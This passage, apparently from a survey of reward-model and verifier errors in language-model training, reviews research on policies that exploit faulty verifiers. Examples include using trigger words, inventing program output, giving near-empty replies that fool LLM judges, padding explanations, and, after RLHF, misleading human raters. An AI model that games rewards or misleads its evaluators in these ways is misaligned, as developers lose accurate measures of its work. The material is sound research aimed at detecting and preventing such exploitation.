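| Reject right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
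| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up performing about as well as it would have with an exact verifier. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it gets worse, sometimes until it is almost never right.

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly caused delays. OLMo was an exception, finishing more than 13 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected half of its right answers. Longer training might have closed that gap.

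All the plateaus and collapses in the table came from wrong answers that the verifier accepted and the policy could learn to produce. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every group then consisted of four accepted answers, which give no training signal, so the policy stopped improving.

Pass@1 overstates the damage from a plateau. With "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen's pass@16 was 90.0%, one point below the clean run, so the policy could still solve almost as many problems but had not learned to solve them reliably. With "python" as the trigger, pass@16 was 4.0%.

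### Why "Certainly" did less harm than "python"

The policies adopted the kind of answer in which the trigger word normally appears, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. When the word was "Certainly", they opened cheerfully and then did ordinary arithmetic, which was mostly correct. When it was "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output, because they had no way to run the code. In one example, the made-up output was about −33.05, while the right answer was 79.637.

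Like the bluffs in the earlier experiments on uncheckable claims, an answer with a trigger word always earns a reward of 1, whereas an ordinary attempt at the start of training succeeds about a fifth of the time. A policy can say "Certainly" and still attempt the sum, but writing a program and inventing its output replaces the attempt.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They compute each answer's advantage as if the exact verifier had scored it, then average over the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose one answer in a group of four is right. Its true advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is about +0.58 if it appears in the right answer and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

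They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
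| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear in right answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or less common. Among phrases that tend to appear in wrong answers, the common ones caused a collapse and the rarer ones did little harm. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over. With "let me verify", it learned to do the sums before it learned to use the phrase.

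So two measurements made before training largely predict the result. But a developer can make them only after finding the trigger, and at that point it would usually be simpler to fix the verifier.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

A verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. They argue that a two-sided error band still centres on the right answer, while a one-sided band pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate every time.

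The same error can also affect some policies and not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. The trigger also did less harm when it worked less reliably. When "python" made a wrong answer pass 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was nearly normal. This would be expected if real attempts at the problem can overtake a trick that earns less than full reward on average.

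A verifier that rejected every answer in English started with a false-negative rate close to 100% but only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words, which confused the language detector.

### Checking exactly every few steps

An exact check may be impractical to run at every step, so Egashira and colleagues tried running one occasionally. With an exact check at every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was delayed instead. With "python", checking every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check at every second step.

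In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which passed both verifiers. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier accepted everything and gave no signal, so nearly all further learning came from the exact steps. A developer using this method would therefore still see perfect scores from the faulty verifier, and would have to judge progress by the exact checks alone.

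These are artificial errors on a simple task. A real verifier can have several faults at once, and those faults may depend on the question as well as the answer. The patterns were the same, however, with a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms.

### A judge that rewarded empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a real case by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It was given the question, the smaller model's answer and the correct answer, and only had to check whether the two answers matched.

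During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Afterwards, the researchers gave it 5,000 new questions, and 94% of its replies contained only the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were sentences such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies correct.

They then gave ten empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them. "Worst case" is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

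| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models are old, and newer judges may do better. More importantly, an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the fault. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted empty replies about five times as often. Ordinary test sets contain almost no replies like "Thought Process:", which are the replies the policy learned to give in training.

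Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution, overlooking the policy's reply. When the question was removed from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies on school mathematics fell from 88% to zero, which fits this explanation. On more general questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so there must be another cause as well. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts made the problem worse on school mathematics.

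Written reasoning can look careful and still reach the wrong verdict. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a problem in which Sara earns $4 for each lawn mowing after her first four. A model checking a solution quoted this condition word for word, then approved the solution even though it counted pay for every mowing.

Zhao and colleagues propose retraining the judge. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty replies and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did, but they did not use it to train a new policy. In a similar study that Gupta and Joshi review, a retrained judge prevented collapses during training, but a new search still found meaningless tokens that the judge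 accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Padded explanations

Anyone who read a few of those replies would have noticed the problem. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied an error that is much harder to see in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their models explained the decisions of access rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features account for each decision.

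The true reward falls if an explanation omits relevant features or cites irrelevant ones. The researchers compared training on this reward with training on several imperfect substitutes. One substitute checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features can never make an explanation less sufficient, so this check doesn't penalise irrelevant ones.

Suppose three features settle a decision and the other seven are irrelevant. An explanation that cites only the three relevant features scores 1 for both sufficiency and true reward, which balances relevance against completeness. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, also scores 1 for sufficiency, but its true reward is about 0.55 because only three of the eight are relevant.

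A 4-billion-parameter model learned to pad in this way. After 150 training steps, its sufficiency score on new rules was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised that reward to 0.871 on average. The number of features cited rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from 5 to 8.6 in another, but the explanations did not get longer overall, so a check on length would have missed the change.

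Another substitute checked only whether the model stated the right decision, as an answer key checks only a final number, so it could not separate right reasons from wrong ones. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested it on pairs of explanations, it scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, with ties counting as half. In training, it soon gave every answer full marks and provided no signal at 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward ended at 0.714, so the explanations got no better even though every decision was right.

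Random errors did as much damage as padding. When the verifier misread each feature's status 15% of the time, it made at least one mistake on about 80% of the ten-feature explanations, and the true reward ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. But the noisy verifier gave rewards of only about 0.52 and 0.35, so the developer would have known that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency check did similar damage while giving near-perfect scores.

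Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. They found that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, after adjusting for how often each preferred the worse of two explanations and how often it gave a training signal. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5.

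The size of the damage did not replicate. Models trained on the sufficiency check scored 0.218 lower than those trained on the true reward in the original runs, but between 0.017 and 0.096 lower in ten runs of the second implementation. The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. In one comparison, greater skill made padding worse, and a model with a better starting score lost 0.087 instead of 0.017.

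The one judge model the researchers tested did no measurable harm. Training with it ended at 0.865, almost the same as with the true reward. The judge only had to list which features an explanation cited, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is correct. When the researchers audited it after these runs, it rated the worse of two explanations higher only about 9% of the time.

### Selecting too hard

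Hidden errors can come to dominate the selected answers even when the policy doesn't change. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the GSM8K problems. They trained a verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then used it for best-of-N selection among a fixed model's answers to new problems.

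With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew to 400 and fell after that. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For example, suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. A batch of 100 contains at least one such solution about 10% of the time, a batch of 400 about 33%, and a batch of 3,200 about 96%.

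The verifier's training data also contained hidden errors. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, and they note that some of those solutions used flawed reasoning. A verifier trained on such labels learns to give high scores to flawed reasoning that tends to reach the right number.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises an imperfect one. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, and optimised answers against each proxy. At first, the scores from both the proxy and the large model rose. Later, the proxy's score kept rising while the large model's score fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

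They describe the true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-N selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly optimisation reduces it. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

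Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more preference data both reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the true reward at any distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

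Random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Among answers with a high proxy score, the expected true reward is then a fixed fraction of that score:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, so optimisation never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires either a different kind of noise, such as noise with more extreme values, or errors that are not just noise.

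*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. Performance by that measure still declined, even though these methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

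Developers need to know how much preference data to collect before optimising a policy hard. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but found no simple formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a given set of comparisons allows a policy to move from its starting point.

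### When people are the verifier

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the large reward model was right by definition, but real raters make mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce the answers they misjudge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by having people judge models' answers from before and after ordinary RLHF. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive or planted a fault in the reward.

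After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people than at answering correctly. The raters' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems. A developer who relied on these raters to measure progress would therefore have overestimated it. The raters' error rate depended on the training of the model they were judging as well as on the raters themselves.

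Errors can become harder to spot even when people play no part in the training reward. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied models that answer questions about images. They had volunteers look for false claims, with 20 seconds for each. An obvious error would be calling a cloudy sky clear. The paper uses the term "elusive" for errors such as calling a boat wooden when the picture doesn't show what it is made of.

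The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rewarding only agreement with reference answers. Ten people then judged whether 100 false statements from each version of the model matched their images. DAPO-V is the researchers' own method.

| Training | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on elusive errors | False statements people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 32.7% | 70.0% |
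| DAPO | 77.3% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| DAPO-V | 79.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

The drop from 70% to 60% doesn't mean the model learned to mislead people. DAPO removed more than half of the errors on questions where errors were obvious but only about a third where they were elusive, so elusive errors made up a larger share of those that remained. With only 100 statements per version, part of the drop could also be chance.

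People may have missed fewer errors in total after DAPO. If the error rates on the test questions also applied to the image descriptions, the share of answers with a missed error would have fallen from about 12% to 9%. But each remaining error would be harder to catch, and people who see fewer obvious mistakes may check less carefully.

DAPO-V penalizes a wrong answer more when people find the error hard to spot. If 20% of the volunteers judged a claim correctly, an error on it gets a weight of 0.8, and if everyone did, the weight is zero. The researchers also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because it would have cancelled the weights. On the same rough calculation, the share of answers with an uncaught error falls to about 5%.

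The method needs questions with known answers and a measurement of how often people get each one wrong. It therefore helps with errors that people overlook in a hurry, but it can't assign a weight to an error that nobody has recognised yet.

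## Preferring certainty on purpose: penalties for a verifier's doubt

A verifier makes larger errors on some answers than on others, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select the one it overrates most. Suppose 100 answers all deserve a score of 0.50, and the verifier's typical error is 0.02 on half of them and 0.15 on the other half. If the errors follow bell curves, the highest score will average about 0.54 in the first half and 0.84 in the second, so an optimiser will nearly always choose an answer from the second half, where the scores are less reliable.

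Ignoring the uncertainty in a verifier's scores does real damage when the answers with uncertain scores are also worse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) simulates a choice among three answers in which the worst one has the least certain score. A policy based on the scores alone did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also accounted for their uncertainty.

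Developers can steer the policy toward answers on which the verifier is more certain. To estimate the verifier's uncertainty, they usually train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. Even models trained on the same data with the same settings can score the same answer differently. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten such models, and the models' scores for one short answer about who created Superman varied widely.

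### From several scores to one

Suppose five reward models score two answers. Answer A gets 0.78, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82. Answer B gets 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.63. The standard deviation is 0.02 for A and 0.15 for B.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.78 | 0.63 | A |
| Average minus one spread | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |

Averaging cancels some of the members' independent errors but ignores how much they disagree. Taking the lowest score lets one model's low score override all the others. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average gives a lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of the reward. Some methods subtract a multiple of the variance (the spread squared) instead. With these numbers, the multiple would have to exceed about 4.5 to put A ahead.

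These penalties only make sense if scores from different reward models are comparable. Only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt have meaning, so one model in the ensemble could score every answer ten points below the others, and its score would then always be the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) avoids this by training each model to keep the average of the two scores in every preference pair near zero.

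A confidence threshold is cruder because it discards doubtful answers altogether. In an invented example, a policy gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right by a familiar method, 10 are right by an unusual one and 40 are wrong. A threshold of 0.5 on the verifier's score keeps all 50 familiar right answers, 9 unusual right answers and 12 wrong ones. A threshold of 0.9 keeps 48 familiar right answers, 3 unusual right answers and 4 wrong ones.

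| Threshold | Answers kept | Share right | Unusual method's share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 71 | 83% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 93% | 6% |

Here the lower threshold removes most of the errors and little of the variety. Raising it to 0.9 removes 8 more wrong answers, but also 6 of the 9 remaining unusual right answers.

### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the averaging, lowest-score and variance rules from one formula:

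cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r runs over the members' scores. They set β to the weight on the KL penalty, though they note that the two could differ. A very large β gives the average and a very small one the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes

average − variance / (2β).

At β = 0.05, the full formula scores A at 0.80 and B at 0.71. The bell-curve version scores B at 0.67, because B's scores are lopsided. At β = 0.01, the bell-curve version puts B below zero, although no ensemble member scored B under 0.63. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, its typical error is about 71% of its true value, which makes the penalty noisy.

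Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, in which doubt raises the reward instead of lowering it. This formula favors uncertain answers because they might be very good, whereas the cautious formula penalizes them because they might be bad. Both formulas are mathematically valid, so preferring certainty requires evidence that it prevents exploitation.

### Early evidence from ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, provided some of the first evidence on penalizing a verifier's doubt. They reused Gao and colleagues' design, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, but replaced the single proxy reward model with an ensemble of five that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

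The ensembles were first used to select the best of up to 12,500 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. All three ways of combining scores improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30%. With flipped preferences, the gains reached about 75%, but averaging still led to overoptimisation, while the lowest-score and variance rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the true reward.

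Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble disagreed about the policy's answers during training with flipped preferences. The variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the average score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the policy to answers the ensemble's models agreed on. The measurement can't show how many good answers the policy gave up as a result.

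### When every verifier makes the same mistake

Suppose all five models give 0.95 to a wrong answer. The spread is zero, so the average, the lowest score and the lower confidence bound are all 0.95, and the wrong answer beats both A and B. Subtracting one spread even increases its lead over B, from 0.05 on average scores to 0.20.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors like this in reward models trained on real preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

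The researchers selected summaries of Reddit posts using single reward models and ensembles of five. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members did not. The rule for combining scores mattered little, and plain averaging was usually the best or close to it. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from cancelling independent errors, and penalising disagreement seems to have added little.

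Ensembles didn't remove the errors that their members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency. An ensemble's members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

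*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share. Even strong models can provide few independent opinions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine frontier models acting as judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

When an ensemble uses less compute, its members may share even more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one model three output layers and found that this worked about as well as three full models. But the three outputs depend on the same internal representation, so they offer little protection against errors in it.

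An alternative is to measure how far an answer lies from familiar data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations differ from those of the fine-tuned model's usual outputs. This can flag an unusual wrong answer even when every reward model scores it highly. But it also penalises unusual correct answers, so guarding against errors that the reward models share discourages novel answers.

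### If B was right

Suppose A and B are both correct, and B is an unusual proof that one of the five models failed to recognise. The base model gives them equally often, and training reaches the best policy at β = 0.05. If the reward is the average score, B makes up 88% of the trained model's A and B answers. Subtracting one spread from the average reduces that share to 35%, and using the lowest score instead reduces it to 5%.

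In this case, subtracting one spread leaves a more even mixture than averaging does, because it removes B's lead. A penalty narrows the policy when the more doubtful answer has no lead. For example, if two right answers both average 0.85, with spreads of 0.02 and 0.15, the unpenalised policy gives them equally often. After subtracting one spread, the policy gives the less doubtful answer about 13 times as often as the other.

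A penalty does more harm when more of the answers the verifier doubts are good. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the samples that verifiers disagreed about were mostly wrong, so a penalty would usually have removed errors. But judges reject more right answers as problems get harder, and if their doubt rises in the same way, a penalty will most affect right answers to hard questions.

The reason for the verifier's uncertainty also matters. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes uncertainty due to ambiguity in people's judgements from uncertainty in the reward model itself. A joke that half the raters love and half dislike can have an uncertain score even with unlimited data, and penalising that uncertainty teaches the policy to avoid divisive jokes. By contrast, more data could reduce the verifier's uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of proof.

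### Learning less from doubtful scores

Some recent methods leave the score unchanged but give answers with uncertain scores less weight in training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each score, then shrink an answer's GRPO advantage when the predicted range is wide. This weakens both rewards and penalties, so an unusual right answer with a low, uncertain score would lose less probability than under ordinary GRPO, but one with a high, uncertain score would gain less.

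They illustrate the method with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a concise, useful answer 8 and a padded one 20, and the group mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The new method cuts the padded answer's advantage almost to zero. But the mean still includes all four scores, so the useful answer stays below it and gets a negative advantage.

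Banerjee and colleagues instead penalize the policy more for changing the probability of an answer the verifier is unsure about, whether up or down. In the simplest version of their method, such an answer stays close to its starting probability. This suppresses unusual answers less than subtracting from their scores does, but it also means good ones become more likely more slowly.

*SEED-GRPO* (2025) applies the idea to whole questions. If the policy's own answers to a question differ widely in meaning, the method shrinks every update on that question to avoid learning from noisy rewards on problems the policy can't yet solve reliably. This slows learning on hard questions, which already provide little signal. On an open-ended question, the method could also treat a variety of right answers as uncertainty.

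### The unmeasured cost in variety

Nobody appears to have measured how many kinds of correct answer a policy stops producing because training penalizes its verifier's doubt.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary policies and 80 uncertainty-aware ones for each combination of language model and reward source. The uncertainty-aware policies' true rewards varied less between training runs. That helps a developer who can do only one run, but a policy that gave the same answer every time could be just as consistent. Banerjee and colleagues also describe a trade-off in reward, since ignoring the uncertainty may produce a better policy when the scores are accurate.

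Pan and colleagues report how accurately their reward model predicts scores, and leave broader tests of the trained policies to future work. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, also without training policies. It finds that the model's size and starting point matter most, and that many earlier studies would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned to predict rewards. A penalty based on a poor estimate of doubt could reduce variety without preventing much exploitation.

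*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant because it measures how varied a cautious model's answers are. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference pairs with three strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model, then trained each version against an ensemble of three reward models. They report that stronger penalties led to less varied answers and more reward hacking later, with damage scores of 31, 43 and 146.

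This is weak evidence because three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the three models' token entropies were nearly identical before the second stage. The penalty also held the policy near its starting point regardless of what the verifier was unsure about, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty on the verifier's doubt.

A direct test could use ModeBench, where a program can identify every right answer and its mode. Researchers would train an ensemble of learned verifiers on some of the problems, then train one policy on the verifiers' average score and another on a lower confidence bound on that score. They would keep the program out of training and use it to count false positives and the modes among right answers. Comparing the policies at equal accuracy would separate the loss of variety caused by the penalty from the loss that comes with learning the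 task.

### Sending doubtful answers for checking

Developers don't have to steer a model away from answers its verifier is uncertain about if they can get a more accurate verdict. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to compare pairs of answers and send the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate judge. They estimate uncertainty from how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data, so unfamiliar answers go to the stronger judge instead of receiving a lower score.

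On RewardBench, a test of whether verifiers pick the better of two answers, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time. Sending the judge the 42.5% of pairs the reward model was least certain about raised this to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. Sending every pair raised it to 92.3%, so most of the possible gain came from the uncertain pairs.

The benefit was smaller in training. A policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate rose to 29.8% when about 18% of training comparisons were sent to the judge because they were doubtful, and to 28.5% when a similar number were sent at random. Xu and colleagues did not report whether checking preserved more varied answers. Checking could do so only where the stronger judge recognises unusual answers that the reward model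 misses.

They also suggest having people check the most doubtful answers and adding their verdicts to the reward model's training data. If a person confirmed that B was right, the policy could get full reward for it, and later reward models would have an example of that kind of proof. An exact test could replace the person for answers that a program can run or a proof checker can verify. Either check would make it safer to seek out doubtful answers with the optimistic formula.

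People's time is the main limit on how often a system can ask for help. *No Free Checker* describes a robot system that asks a person to take over when its situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a fixed budget of interventions. The robot must ask early enough to prevent the failure but rarely enough that the person can keep up. A language model judge faces a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the judge should seek further guidance when it needs to, but warns that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

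Checking only doubtful answers would also miss the wrong answer that all five models scored at 0.95, so developers would need to check a random sample of confident answers too. If 1% of the confident answers share an error, checking 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of catching it, provided the person or test doing the checking doesn't make the same mistake.

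## Models trained on their own confidence

A developer can train a policy on its own confidence instead of a separate verifier's. This needs no answer key or human ratings, so it works even on questions nobody has answered. It is also the extreme case of training on a verifier's confidence, because the policy and the verifier are the same model and share every misconception.

### Rewards computed from the policy's own answers

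He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare five intrinsic rewards:

- Majority voting: the policy answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns 1. Three matching answers out of eight can be enough.
- Self-certainty: an answer earns more if, at each token, the policy's probabilities for the next token are far from equal.
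- Token-level entropy: an answer earns more if the policy is less uncertain, on average, about each next token.
- Trajectory-level entropy: the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the policy chose.
- Probability: the reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.

None of these formulas contains the right answer.

The idea comes from pseudo-labelling in image classification. A classifier trained on a few labelled photographs guesses labels for many unlabelled ones, then trains on its guesses as if they were correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that in a simple version of this method the classifier overfits to its own wrong guesses, which they call confirmation bias. They reduced the bias by blending pairs of images and their labels,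 and by including a minimum number of images with real labels in every batch.

### What voting does to a single problem

Let p be the probability that the policy gives its most common answer to a problem. If that answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, the tilted distribution described earlier gives the ideal result of one round of training:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

At β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, or about 2.7, so a p of 0.40 becomes 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. A policy that usually gives 77 as the sum of the primes below 20, which is correct, concentrates on its answer at the same rate as one that usually gives 75.

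He et al. prove that p, the probability of the most common answer, converges to 1 under two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must move p at least a fixed fraction of the way to its ideal new value. With ideal updates, the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/β) per round. Training converges to a filtered model that keeps only the solutions reaching the original majority answer.

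The proof also measures the KL penalty from the current policy at the start of each round. If the penalty were always measured from the base model, the target at β = 1 would be 0.64 in every round, and p would stop there. But developers usually use much weaker penalties. When He and colleagues tried a weight of 0.005, it delayed the eventual fall in accuracy by only about 40 steps. At that weight the factor e^(1/β) is e^200, so the policy can become nearly certain even if the penalty is measured from the base model.

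They checked the assumptions by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 13% to 39% after ten steps and to 99.8% after fifty. This was a favourable test, though, because so many samples make the vote stable and training on other problems wasn't changing the same parameters.

Taking more samples makes the vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors that occur because the policy's most common answer is wrong from errors that occur because a small sample misses the most common answer by chance. Extra samples fix only the chance errors. When the policy's most common answer is wrong, they make the vote more likely to choose it. For example,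 if a problem has two possible answers and the policy is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 15 samples is right about 21% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2% of the time.

### A rise and then a fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first matched, and sometimes beat, a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising.

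Gupta and Joshi tracked reward accuracy, the share of samples that got the same reward as they would have from the answer key. They report that in one run where a model was trained on its own confidence, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps.

Reward accuracy can be moderate even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15, and eight samples contain three 12s, one 15 and four other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 12s and rejects the 15, but it correctly gives the other four nothing, so reward accuracy is 50%. If training turns all eight answers into 12, reward accuracy drops to zero. Scattered wrong answers therefore limit the number of incorrect rewards early on, but this effect disappears as training makes the policy's answers more alike.

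Tuning changed when accuracy fell but rarely prevented the fall. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted through one pass over the data, about 260 steps. Even the most stable settings failed by roughly step 1,000.

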